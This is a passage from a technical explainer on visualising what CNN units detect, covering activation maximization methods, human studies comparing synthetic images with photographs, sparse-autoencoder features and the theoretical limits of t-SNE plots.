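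None of these operations prevents repetition. In *Saliency-Driven Class Impressions for Feature Visualization of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Addepalli, Tamboli and colleagues generated an image for the class "Madagascar cat" that contained two cats after 100 steps, three after 200 and four after 500, since adding another cat is an easy way to raise the score. To prevent this, they grew the image outwards from its most active spot, inside a circle that widened step by step. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes a similar remedy, which confines some of the optimisation to the centre of the image. Both methods assume a single object, so they would hide it if a unit responded more strongly to several.

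### Random shifts and Fourier coordinates

Olah and colleagues also randomly shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels before every step. The optimisation therefore maximises the average response over many slightly different versions of the image.

Maximizing the unit's average response over small shifts and rotations of the image suppresses patterns that work only in one exact position. For example, a unit with weights of 1 and −1 responds to a bright pixel with a dark one to its right. One-pixel stripes that alternate between 1 and −1 give a response of 2 when they line up with the weights and −2 after a shift of one pixel, so the average is zero. The assumption is that a real object still excites the unit after it has moved or turned a little. That is usually reasonable for a late layer, but less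 so for a unit that detects an exact angle.

Olah and colleagues also adjusted the waves that make up an image rather than its pixels. The Fourier transform expresses an image as a sum of waves of different spacings and directions, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). They scaled the coefficients of these waves to compensate for the greater strength of widely spaced waves in natural images. They also separated the colour channels, whose values are strongly correlated in photographs.

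A change of coordinates makes the search take a different path through the same set of images. If a wave's strength in the image is its coefficient times a scale factor s, a gradient step on the coefficient changes the wave in proportion to s². A low-frequency wave with a scale of 10 therefore changes 100 times as much per step as a high-frequency wave with a scale of 1 and the same gradient. Olah and colleagues could not establish whether this only speeds up the search or also leads it to different peaks, but the change of coordinates seemed to reduce noise even with every other regulariser turned off.

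They combined shifts and Fourier coordinates to visualise every channel of GoogLeNet. *Feature Visualization* (2017), the Google Research post announcing the article, describes a sequence from edges to textures, patterns and then parts of objects. Zeiler and Fergus had seen a similar progression in photographs, so two rather different methods broadly agree on how features change with depth.

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) report in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that this recipe fails on newer networks, such as a revised 50-layer ResNet, however many random changes one adds. High frequencies eventually return and dominate the image. Their method, MACO, fixes each wave's magnitude at its average across a set of natural images and optimises only the phases. This halves the number of values to adjust and makes λ unnecessary.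 The only random changes it needs are cropping and added noise.

Phase was chosen because, in experiments, people recognised objects much more by an image's phases than by its magnitudes. Fixing the magnitudes is a strict assumption, though. No single photograph has exactly the average spectrum, and the image made for a unit that responds only to fine mesh would still have the usual share of gradual variation.

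The case against the older recipe is not settled. Zhu and Cangelosi used Fourier coordinates with random shifts, scaling and rotation on the same revised ResNet. They report that the images for "ladybug" had red and black spots and those for "monarch butterfly" had orange and black wings. Both verdicts on this network depend largely on how the researchers themselves interpreted the pictures.

### DeepDream: starting from a photograph

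Another way to obtain natural structure is to start activation maximization from a photograph. DeepDream, a program released in 2015 by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka at Google, does this and became popular for its hallucinatory pictures. It usually maximises the sum of the squared activations of a whole layer rather than the activation of one unit. *Sensory Optimization* (2019) describes this procedure alongside ordinary feature visualization. The two use the same loop and differ only in the objective and the starting image.

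Squaring the activations gives strong responses more weight. The gradient of a² is 2a times the gradient of a, so the gradient is multiplied by 6 for an activation of 3, by 2 for an activation of 1, and by 0 for an activation of 0. If a cloud slightly excites a map that responds to dog faces, the first steps make the cloud a little more doglike. This raises the activation and strengthens the next step, until a dog's face appears in the sky.

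A DeepDream picture shows which patterns a layer can amplify in a particular photograph. If a dog appears in a cloud, that doesn't show that the classifier had mistaken the cloud for a dog, because the original activation may have been far too weak to affect the class scores. The patterns also depend on the photograph, so the same layer could produce birds or buildings from a different sky.

### Learned image priors

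Rules such as smoothness are priors, or assumptions about which images are likely, but they describe natural images only crudely. A second network can learn a prior from photographs. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) used a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers called a code into an image. Dosovitskiy and his co-author Brox had already trained this generator to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the activations of CaffeNet, a close variant of AlexNet. They trained it to match the original photographs in pixels and in features, and to produce images that another network, trained to tell reconstructions from real photographs, would classify as real.

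Nguyen and colleagues kept both the generator G and the network under study fixed and searched for the code y that maximises

a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖.

The gradient runs back from the unit through the image into the code. The search also keeps each number in the code within limits derived from real photographs. Codes from the first fully connected layer gave the best images, with coherent objects and natural colours, while those from convolutional layers gave repeated fragments. But the search can find only images that the generator can produce. Faces of people and animals came out badly for hidden units, even though older methods could show them.

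More recent work uses diffusion models, which turn random noise into a realistic image by removing a little noise at a time. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods from 2025, DiffExplainer and DEXTER, that optimise the text prompt given to such a model until its images excite the chosen unit. This restricts the search to what a prompt can express. Zhou and colleagues argue that this approach can work for class scores but often fails for internal features that have no name. They group VITAL, another method from 2025, with MACO because both optimise an image directly.

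They also criticise that approach in general, because the most probable image can be very unlike a typical one. For any penalty R, maximising a(x) − λR(x) gives the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(a(x) − λR(x)), so the penalty acts as a prior, exp(−λR(x)). With R = ‖x‖² and λ = 0.5, this prior treats the pixels as independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Its most probable image is blank, but a random sample looks like television static, and with 150,528 numbers its length ‖x‖ is almost always close to √150,528, or 388.

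Zhou and colleagues propose drawing a set of images from the distribution

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(βa(x))

where p is the distribution of natural images and β sets how strongly the unit's response counts. Among all distributions with the same average response, this one stays closest to p, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose that 90% of images give a response of 0, 9% give 2 and 1% give 4. With β = 1, the shares become 43%, 31% and 26%. With β = 3, almost 98% of the samples come from the strongest group. Their method, EnergyDPS, uses a diffusion model in place of p and, at every denoising step, moves the image up the gradient of the response.

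The tests of EnergyDPS used a convolutional network from the DINOv3 family and studied features, which are patterns of activity that a separate network had learned to pick out, rather than single neurons. Four people and two language models rated how clearly the images for each of 100 features shared a theme, on a scale of 1 to 4, without knowing which method had made them. The four people gave EnergyDPS an average of 2.92, compared with 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer. The three methods produced similar activations, so EnergyDPS didn't gain clarity simply by exciting the features less. But the panel was small, and the ratings didn't measure whether the theme was correct. Diffusion sampling is also slower and needs more memory.

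### How much of the picture comes from the network?

The linear example shows what a stronger prior costs. Replace the penalty λ‖x‖² with λ‖x − μ‖², where μ is some typical natural image. The optimum becomes

x = μ + w/(2λ).

The picture is now the sum of μ, which comes from the prior, and w/(2λ), which comes from the network. With w = (3, −1) and μ = (1, 1), a weak prior of λ = 0.5 gives (4, 0), so the filter has a large effect. A strong prior of λ = 5 gives (1.3, 0.9), which is much closer to μ and would be similar for many other filters.

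Olah and colleagues arrange the methods along this line, from unregularised noise through penalties and random shifts to learned priors and finally real photographs from a dataset. The pictures become more realistic but also more likely to include things that merely accompany the unit's pattern in photographs. If a generator has learned that lawn mowers stand on grass, the grass in its picture of a lawn mower may come from the generator or from the classifier. Fel and colleagues consider the two contributions impossible to separate, so they avoid learned priors.

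Nguyen and colleagues tested how far their generator's prior could override what a network had learned. They trained three versions of CaffeNet, each on 1,000 classes of ordinary ImageNet photographs and 1,000 classes of altered ones. They altered the photographs by cutting them into quarters and shuffling the pieces for one version, swapping the colour channels for another, and blurring them for the third. The same generator produced cut-up objects, wrong colours and washed-out details for the altered classes, and mostly normal pictures for the ordinary ones. These differences must have come from the classifiers, so the prior had not erased what they had learned.

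The test covers large, deliberate differences in networks that share the architecture the generator was trained on. When Nguyen and colleagues applied the generator to GoogLeNet and a 50-layer ResNet, the images were worse, more so for ResNet, whose architecture is less like CaffeNet's. A blurred image from this method could therefore mean that the network learned the class poorly or that the generator is poorly suited to the network. They also found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a unit and how recognisable it was, so a clear image is not evidence of a strong response.

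A practical precaution is to visualise the same unit under several priors, as Yosinski and colleagues did by displaying their four settings together. If grass appears around the lawn mower both with a generator and with only a blur and random shifts, the generator is less likely to have added it.

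## Do synthesised images show what a unit detects?

Someone who understands a unit from its synthesised image should be able to predict how it responds to new photographs. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether people can. Participants saw two ImageNet photographs, one among those that most activate a feature map in GoogLeNet and one among those that least activate it, and had to pick the one with the higher activation. In some trials they were guided by nine synthetic images with very high activations and nine with very low ones, made with Olah and colleagues' method. In others the guide was the same number of photographs, and in the rest there was no guide.

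Ten people took part in the first experiment. Without guide images, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Synthetic images raised their accuracy to 82%, so the images contain information about the unit. Photographs raised it to 92%, and people reached correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. A second experiment, with 23 people, varied the number of guide images.

| Guide images | Synthetic | Photographs |
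|---|---|---|
| First experiment: nine strongest and nine weakest | 82% | 92% |
| Second experiment: nine strongest and nine weakest | 72% | 91% |
| Second experiment: only the strongest | about 65% | 73% |

People who knew CNNs well did no better than the others. Accuracy was not significantly higher for feature maps that Olah and colleagues had chosen as easy to interpret, so an unlucky choice of maps doesn't explain the result.

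One objection is that photographs had an unfair advantage as guides because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that the method is meant to explain how a network handles natural images. That is a fair answer, but advocates of synthetic images also claim that these images contain only what excites a unit. Photographs can't show whether a unit responds to dogs' eyes or dogs' faces, for example, because the two nearly always appear together.

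### Predicting what happens when part of a photograph is covered

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested that claim, again on GoogLeNet. They took a photograph that strongly excited a unit and made two copies, each with a square of 90×90 pixels covered. In one copy the square was placed where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where the activation stayed highest. Participants had to pick the copy that excited the unit more, which should be easy for anyone who knows what causes the response.

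A separate group of 50 crowd workers saw each kind of guide. Workers shown synthetic images were right about 68% of the time. Those shown photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important spot were right 66% to 67% of the time. With no guide, people still scored 60%, presumably because they guessed that the main object mattered. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less hidden scores 63%, without any knowledge of the unit.

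Synthetic images therefore helped a little, but no more than photographs did, and the test showed no sign of the special causal benefit. The test may be too coarse to detect a small benefit, since a 90-pixel square can easily cover both the eye and the rest of the face.

### Newer networks and harder comparisons

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the task of choosing between two photographs on nine networks, including two Vision Transformers and ConvNeXt, a much more recent CNN than GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014. They collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units, and about 76,000 responses passed their quality checks. For all seven CNNs, photographs guided participants better than synthetic images did. They made no synthetic images for the two transformers because they knew of no generally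 accepted way to do so.

The ranking has therefore held on newer CNNs, at least for this recipe. Researchers had tuned the recipe mostly on GoogLeNet, and Zimmermann and colleagues changed only the number of steps and the diversity term for each network. Fel and colleagues had found that the same recipe fails on newer networks, so some of the gap may come from the recipe rather than from activation maximization in general. The experiment did not include MACO.

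In a further test on two versions of the 50-layer ResNet, people chose between slightly less extreme photographs. The stronger one now came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, so one photograph in a hundred activated the unit more. Accuracy fell close to chance with synthetic images, and it also fell sharply with photographs. Learning what the unit's most extreme responses look like had told people little about its ordinary behaviour.

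Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) showed in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that the task itself has a flaw. They replaced the strongest guide photographs with ones from the middle of the unit's range, which give almost no information about what excites it. Accuracy should have dropped to 50%, but it was 60.0% for the 50-layer ResNet and 53.6% for a Vision Transformer, because participants could still use the weakest images to rule out a wrong answer. Zimmermann and colleagues had scored the ResNet at 83% and the transformer at 80%. Measured from the new baselines, the transformer does better, at about 26 points above baseline compared with 23 for the ResNet.

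This undermines comparisons between networks more than the comparison between photographs and synthesised images. In Borowski and colleagues' second experiment, some participants saw only the images that activated the unit most strongly, so they had no other images to help them rule out answers. Photographs still helped them more than synthesised images did.

Photographs are a better guide than synthesised images to what a unit detects, but they are still biased. In their work on EnergyDPS, Zhou and colleagues point out that when strong responses are rare, most photographs above any threshold lie only just above it. Changing the threshold slightly can then change many of the selected photographs and suggest a different meaning for the unit.

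### Networks altered to produce false pictures

Synthetic images can also be completely wrong. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks whose synthetic images were unrelated to how the networks classify photographs. The method works because activation maximization starts from noise and ends with an image that clearly isn't a photograph, so a small classifier added to the network can tell which kind of input it is receiving.

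Suppose that unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. The added classifier E outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. A new unit A combines the three, with k standing for some large number:

A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

Let k be 100. For a photograph of feathers with F = 8, D = 0 and E = 1, the first term is ReLU(−100) = 0 and the second is 8, so A behaves like the feather unit. During activation maximization, E is 0, so with F = 2 and D = 5 the first term is 5 and the second is ReLU(−98) = 0. The gradient passes only through D, so the search produces an image of a doughnut.

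Geirhos and colleagues added such a circuit to every class score in GoogLeNet, and could swap the units' synthesised images or replace them with the Mona Lisa. The classifier was right for 99.49% of held-out images, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method needs no classifier. It adds units with a very negative bias, which stay at zero for photographs and become active only during the search, because synthetic images usually produce much higher activations than any photograph. With this method, all 512 units in one layer of a 50-layer ResNet gave nearly the same picture, and accuracy didn't change.

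Someone had to build these networks deliberately, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that such tampering may rarely be plausible. A researcher who trained a network has no reason to suspect it, but an outside auditor does, because the company under inspection might have something to hide. The auditor could look for added parts, but in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) altered the synthesised images for both CNNs and Vision Transformers without adding any. They also proposed a defence against this manipulation.

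### Do both kinds of image take the same path?

The altered networks sent photographs and synthetic images along different paths. Geirhos and colleagues then checked whether an ordinary GoogLeNet does something similar. They made synthetic images for its class scores, where each unit's intended meaning is known. If the image for "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

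For each layer, they computed the rank correlation between the activations produced by two images. They then rescaled the correlation so that two photographs of the same class score 1 on average and two photographs of different classes score 0. Suppose two cat photographs correlate at 0.5, and a cat photograph and an aeroplane photograph at 0.3. A synthetic cat image that correlates with cat photographs at 0.4 would score 0.5.

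Over the first two thirds of the network, the scores were close to 0, meaning that the synthetic images resembled photographs of their own class only about as much as photographs of an unrelated class do. Similarity rose only in the last third. Some difference is expected in the early layers, which respond to edges and textures, but the scores were also low in later layers that supposedly respond to parts of objects.

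The result shows that GoogLeNet processes the two kinds of image differently. It is weaker evidence that the synthetic cat shares no cat features with photographs. Any two photographs share general properties, such as natural lighting and a typical mix of coarse and fine detail, which contribute to the correlation that defines a score of 0. A synthetic image without these properties could have some cat features and still score 0. The check also covers only one network and one way of synthesising images, and Geirhos and colleagues recommend running it on every new method.

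### What the highest point reveals about a function

A better recipe would not remove all of these problems, because activation maximization looks only for the point where a function is highest. Geirhos and colleagues asked how well someone could predict a unit's response to a new image if they knew exactly which images give its highest and lowest responses, and how large those responses are.

Guessing the midpoint between a unit's lowest and highest responses is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, including trained ones, no way of interpreting the two images can guarantee a smaller maximum error. No interpretation can even guarantee a correct judgement of whether the new response is nearer the highest or the lowest.

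The same holds for linear units with more than one input. For example, two units might each receive two pixels with values between 0 and 1, one with weights (3, 1) and the other with weights (1, 3). Both respond most to the image (1, 1), with a value of 4, and least to (0, 0), with a value of 0. Their synthetic images are therefore identical. But for the image (1, 0), the first unit gives 3 and the second gives 1.

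The penalty on ‖x‖² from the previous section would distinguish these two units, because it makes the optimal image proportional to the weights. But one can read the weights from the image only if one already knows that the unit is linear. This fits the proofs' general conclusion that synthetic images are reliable only for someone who already knows a lot about the network.

These are statements about guarantees, so they don't establish how often people are misled in practice. The 82% accuracy in Borowski and colleagues' first experiment shows that the images can be informative about an ordinary network if the comparison is easy enough.

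### Treating the picture as a hypothesis

Geirhos and colleagues still recommend the method for exploration rather than confirmation, together with photographs and other evidence. A researcher whose synthetic image shows eyes surrounded by fur can collect photographs with eyes but no fur and with fur but no eyes, then measure the unit's response to each to check whether the image was misleading.

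Shinkle (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, used synthetic images to study the brain. Shinkle trained a linear model to predict activity in the human visual system from the activations of Inception V3, a successor to GoogLeNet, and then synthesised images that maximised the predicted activity of particular brain regions. Shinkle showed these images to people in an fMRI scanner, which measures brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. This tested the images without relying on the network that produced them.

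Repeated searches give different images, so a researcher also has to decide which to take as the hypothesis about what the unit detects. The image with the highest activation may not be the easiest to recognise. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, synthesised images for a model that predicts brain activity, running the search five times for each of seven regions. For the region that responds to faces, the image with the clearest face did not have the highest predicted response. The image with the highest predicted response raised the prediction about four times as much as a photograph of a real face, although they tried only one photograph.

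Bladon and Bent picked out the clearest face by eye, so their observation is an example rather than a measurement. Their model also uses features from a video transformer, not a CNN, although Nguyen and colleagues had already found no correlation between activation and recognisability in a CNN. Bladon and Bent suggest choosing a representative image by inspection, but people who expect a face will choose the image that looks most like one. Showing all five results avoids having to choose.

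### Units with several meanings

Even an accurate synthesised image can be incomplete. Some units are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several unrelated things. If a unit responds to both wheels and fur, one search may produce an image of only wheels, and another may produce a mixture that resembles nothing in particular.

According to the superposition hypothesis, some units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated features, because networks represent more features than they have units. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the layer's vector space rather than to a single unit. Suppose the outputs of two units before ReLU are (0.8, 0.6) for a wheel and (0.6, −0.8) for fur. The first unit responds to both. But the weighted sum 0.8 × (first unit) + 0.6 × (second unit) is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1 for a wheel and 0.48 − 0.48 = 0 for fur, so it responds only to the wheel.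 With a third feature, the three directions could not all be at right angles in two dimensions, so every weighted sum would also respond slightly to the other features.

Activation maximization works for a direction as well as for a unit. If h(x) is the layer's vector for image x and v is the direction, the search maximises v·h(x), and the rest of the algorithm stays the same. Finding directions worth visualising is difficult. When Bau and colleagues rotated AlexNet's fifth layer at random, the resulting mixtures of units matched far fewer concepts than single units did.

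A sparse autoencoder learns the directions from data. It is a small extra network that approximates the layer's vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

The vectors d are the directions, and each z measures how strongly one of them is present. Training minimises the squared error of this sum and penalises the total size of the z values, so most of them are zero for any one image. Some versions instead keep only a fixed number of the largest values. A researcher can then choose one z and search for the image that maximises it.

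*SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) did this for an 18-layer ResNet trained to recognise the ten classes of Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. Flovik trained the autoencoder on the averaged feature maps just before the class scores. One of its features was active mainly for golf balls. The image search for this feature started from noise and produced first circular shapes, then objects with a golf ball's dimpled surface.

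Flovik then tested what the features do by changing the network's final weights:

w′ = w · max(0, 1 − α|c|)

Here c is the feature's contribution to the number that the weight multiplies, and α sets the strength of the change. If c is 0.5, the weight falls to half its value at α = 1 and to zero at α = 2. Suppressing the main church feature reduced accuracy on churches almost to zero and had little effect on the other classes. In a photograph with both a church and a golf ball, the network's answer changed from "church" to "golf ball".

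Another feature was active for tower-like shapes in photographs of churches and old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it made the network worse at recognising petrol pumps but hardly affected churches, presumably because the network has other ways to recognise a church. A picture of the feature could not have shown this difference. However, the edits only show that a feature matters for a class, not that it detects the details in its synthetic image, such as the dimples. Ten very different classes are also an easy case for such edits. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, more features were shared between classes and the edits had more side effects.

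Choosing by eye which units need this treatment would take a long time. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes automatic measures of how clear a unit's example images are and how many meanings they seem to have. In user studies, the measures correlated with people's judgements at above 0.74.

Sparse-autoencoder features are not automatically easy to understand either. Colin and colleagues tested them in six Vision Transformers. Participants saw a feature's synthetic image, made with MACO, beside nine photographs that strongly activated it and heatmaps of where it was active. They then clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph, rather than choosing between two images. Median scores ranged from 71 to 86, on a scale where chance is 50. Because everyone saw all three kinds of evidence together, the scores don't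 show how much the synthetic images contributed.

Participants also described features in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels, with an average rating of 3.68. But DINOv2 had the lowest score for predicting where a feature would respond, and participants' descriptions of its features agreed least.

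## What does a t-SNE plot of a network's features show?

A t-SNE plot covers a whole layer, unlike activation maximization. Images with similar vectors in that layer should appear close together on a plane.

To make the plot, a researcher runs a few thousand images through the network and records one layer's output for each. This is usually a late layer, such as the one just before AlexNet's class scores, which gives a vector of 4,096 numbers per image. t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) then assigns each vector two coordinates without using class labels. Afterwards, the researcher colours the points by class or draws a small copy of each image at its point.

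A two-dimensional plot cannot preserve all the distances between such vectors. In 4,096 dimensions, 4,097 points can all be the same distance apart, but on a plane only three can. In *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) therefore gave priority to keeping near neighbours close together.

### Neighbour probabilities and perplexity

For an image i with vector xᵢ, the algorithm first turns its distances to the other images into probabilities:

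p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

The sum runs over every image k except i. The formula is the softmax function again, with −‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/2σᵢ² in place of the class scores. The probability is high for images close to i and falls to almost zero for distant ones, and the width σᵢ sets how quickly it falls.

Perplexity sets the width. It is 2 to the power H, where H = −Σ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i) is the entropy of image i's probabilities in bits. If an image gave equal probability to eight others and none to the rest, H would be 3 and the perplexity 8, so perplexity is roughly the number of neighbours that count. Here are the values for an image with only three others, at distances of 1, 2 and 3:

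| Width σ | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 3 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 18% | 1% | 1.7 |
| 2 | 49% | 33% | 18% | 2.8 |

The researcher chooses one perplexity for the whole plot, typically between 5 and 50, and the algorithm searches for the width that gives each image that perplexity. Images in crowded regions get smaller widths than isolated images.

The algorithm then combines the two probabilities for each pair of images into one value, pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j))/2n, where n is the number of images. For any image i, the probabilities p(j|i) add up to 1 however far it is from the others, so the values pᵢⱼ for its pairs add up to at least 1/2n.

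### Matching the probabilities on the plane

On the plane, where image i has position yᵢ, a different formula gives the similarities:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

The sum covers all pairs of different images. The curve 1/(1 + d²) is a Student t-distribution, which falls much more slowly than a Gaussian. Similarity drops to a thousandth of its maximum when two points are 2.6 units apart under the Gaussian exp(−d²), but 31.6 units apart under the t-distribution. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose the t-distribution because a plane has too little room for all the points at a moderate distance from a given one. With Gaussian similarities, many weak attractions crowd the points together in the middle. The slower curve lets moderately different images move far apart, which opens gaps between groups.

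The algorithm looks for the positions that minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of similarities:

C = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ)

Separating true neighbours raises this cost much more than placing dissimilar images side by side. Suppose that image A lies between B and C, and that the values of p are 0.49 for the pair AB, 0.49 for AC and 0.02 for BC. A plot that moves C away from both A and B might have q values of 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02 for the same pairs, giving a cost of 1.24. A plot that places all three at equal distances has q values of ⅓ each, and its cost is only 0.32.

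The search starts from random positions close together and follows the gradient downhill:

∂C/∂yᵢ = 4 Σ (pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ)(yᵢ − yⱼ)/(1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)

Two points attract each other when p exceeds q and repel each other when q exceeds p. In their experiments, van der Maaten and Hinton multiplied every p by 4 for the first 50 of 1,000 steps. This "early exaggeration" pulls similar points into tight clusters with empty space between them, so whole clusters can still move past each other. The objective function has many local minima, so different random starts can give different plots.

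### Early plots of CNN features

Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013), in *DeCAF*, applied t-SNE to features from a network with AlexNet's architecture. They used ImageNet's validation photographs because the network might have overfitted its training photographs. They coloured the points by broad categories, such as indoor and outdoor, rather than by the 1,000 classes. The network had received no labels for these categories, but they formed clear clusters in the first fully connected layer, though not in the first pooling layer. This later layer also separated indoor from outdoor scenes in SUN-397, a set of scene photographs not used in training. They concluded that the late features were a good starting point for recognising new classes.

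They also plotted photographs of office objects, some taken with a webcam and some with a digital SLR camera. With the network's features, all the scissors lay together regardless of the camera. With SURF, an older hand-designed description of images, some scissors lay closest to chairs and mugs.

Donahue and colleagues checked this impression by training a linear classifier on only the SLR photographs. It classified 91.5% of the webcam photographs correctly with the network's features and 38.8% with SURF. When the training images were product photographs from Amazon, accuracy with the network's features fell to 52.2%, so the features were far less robust to that change than the plot of the two cameras might suggest. Because the classifiers tested individual classes, only the plots support the indoor–outdoor grouping.

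Andrej Karpathy made a well-known map that places photographs at their t-SNE positions, computed from the 4,096 numbers just before the classifier. Boats appear near other boats, spaghetti near spaghetti, and dogs near other animals. The CS231n notes on his 2016 lecture present the map as showing which images are similar for a CNN. That reading fits close neighbours, because t-SNE's cost function penalises placing similar points far apart. People usually also look at the clusters, their sizes and the distances between them.

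### Does a cluster on the plot exist in the layer?

*Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (Li and Mossel, 2026) reviews proofs that clusters in the data appear on the plot under certain conditions. Linderman and Steinerberger showed that well-separated clusters shrink exponentially during early exaggeration. Arora, Hu and Kothari showed that round, well-separated clusters also end that phase apart from one another. For Gaussian clusters in d dimensions with a variance of 1 in every direction, a distance of d^(1/4) between centres is enough, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

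That is a weak requirement. For d = 4,096, d^(1/4) is 8, while two points from the same cluster are typically √(2 × 4,096), or about 90, apart. Even allowing for the omitted factors, t-SNE can reveal clusters whose separation is small compared with the distances between points within them.

The proofs assume an exaggeration factor that grows with the number of images, whereas a common value in practice is 12. They also describe the plot at the end of early exaggeration, before the remaining steps rearrange it. Real features may not form round Gaussian clouds, especially after ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. In 2021, Yang and colleagues found well-clustered real datasets that t-SNE failed to display as clusters even after reasonable tuning, a result discussed in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025).

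A single extra point can also hide clusters. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated them. When they added one point at the mean of the data, the separation disappeared. The squared distance between two random points in the same cluster is about 4,000, but the squared distance from a point to the cluster's centre is only about 2,000, because the centre has no random variation. If the two centres are not too far apart, the added point is therefore the nearest neighbour of almost every other point. t-SNE then assigns it much of each point's neighbour probability, which pulls the points together.

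All these positive theorems start from clustered data and prove that the plot will be clustered. They don't guarantee that clusters seen in a plot exist in the data, which is what someone looking at the plot has to infer.

### Squared distances of 1 and 4, or of 101 and 104

Add a constant c to every squared distance between two different images. In the formula for p(j|i), the numerator becomes

exp(−(‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² + c)/2σᵢ²) = exp(−c/2σᵢ²) · exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/2σᵢ²).

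Adding a constant c to every squared distance between different points multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator of t-SNE's neighbour probabilities by exp(−c/2σᵢ²), which cancels. The probabilities are unchanged at every width σᵢ, so the perplexity search selects the same widths. From the same starting positions, t-SNE then produces the same plot.

Suppose an image has two neighbours, at squared distances of 1 and 4, so the second is twice as far away as the first. With 2σ² = 1, their probabilities are 95.3% and 4.7%. Squared distances of 101 and 104 give the same probabilities, even though the second neighbour is then only 1.5% farther away than the first (10.20 compared with 10.05).

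Such data can be constructed by giving each image an extra dimension of its own and moving it √(c/2) along that dimension. The squared distance between any two images then grows by c/2 + c/2 = c. In a network's layer, this would correspond to each image's vector having a large component that no other image shares.

Donahue and colleagues remarked that t-SNE depends only on distances. More exactly, the plot depends on the differences between squared distances, relative to the width of the Gaussian that t-SNE centres on each image.

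The silhouette score measures how well separated the clusters are in the network's feature space, which the t-SNE plot does not show. For each image, let a be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is (b − a)/max(a, b), averaged over all images. It is close to 1 when clusters are compact and far apart, and 0 when there is no separation. If all squared distances are 1 within clusters and 4 between them, the score is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. Adding 100 to every squared distance lowers the score to 0.015.

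Bergam and colleagues proved that for any dataset divided into clusters of at least two points, and any fraction ε between 0 and 1, there is another dataset with a silhouette score ε times as high but exactly the same possible final t-SNE plots at every perplexity. They built such an "impostor" for a dataset of 2,638 blood cells, each described by 50 numbers. The impostor's clusters were barely separated, but its plot looked essentially the same as the original's.

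The impostor keeps the order of every point's neighbours, so images in a cluster are still closer to each other than to images outside it. The plot shows that order but doesn't reliably show how much closer they are.

Researchers often reduce the data with principal component analysis (PCA) before running t-SNE. Van der Maaten and Hinton did this, keeping the 30 directions of greatest variation. The added constant lies partly in the directions that PCA discards, so the two plots no longer match exactly. But Bergam and colleagues still made similar-looking plots from data with very different degrees of clustering.

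t-SNE ignores a constant added to every squared distance, which can also be useful because independent noise in many dimensions adds nearly the same amount to each one. This helps explain how t-SNE can find clusters even when the distance between their centres is only a small fraction of the typical distance between points.

### Images that are almost equally far apart

Adding a large enough constant to the squared distances and then rescaling makes any dataset almost equidistant. Bergam and colleagues deduce that every plot t-SNE can produce, for any data, can also come from points whose distances are arbitrarily close to equal. They changed the squared distances among 200 equidistant points by at most 1% and got strikingly different plots. This matters in practice because high-dimensional data are often close to equidistant.

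Li and Mossel studied the same kind of data and reached a seemingly opposite result. If all points are exactly equidistant, the plot that minimises t-SNE's loss has every point at the same spot. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are nearly equidistant, and Li and Mossel proved that the optimal plot places almost all of them in a tiny circle.

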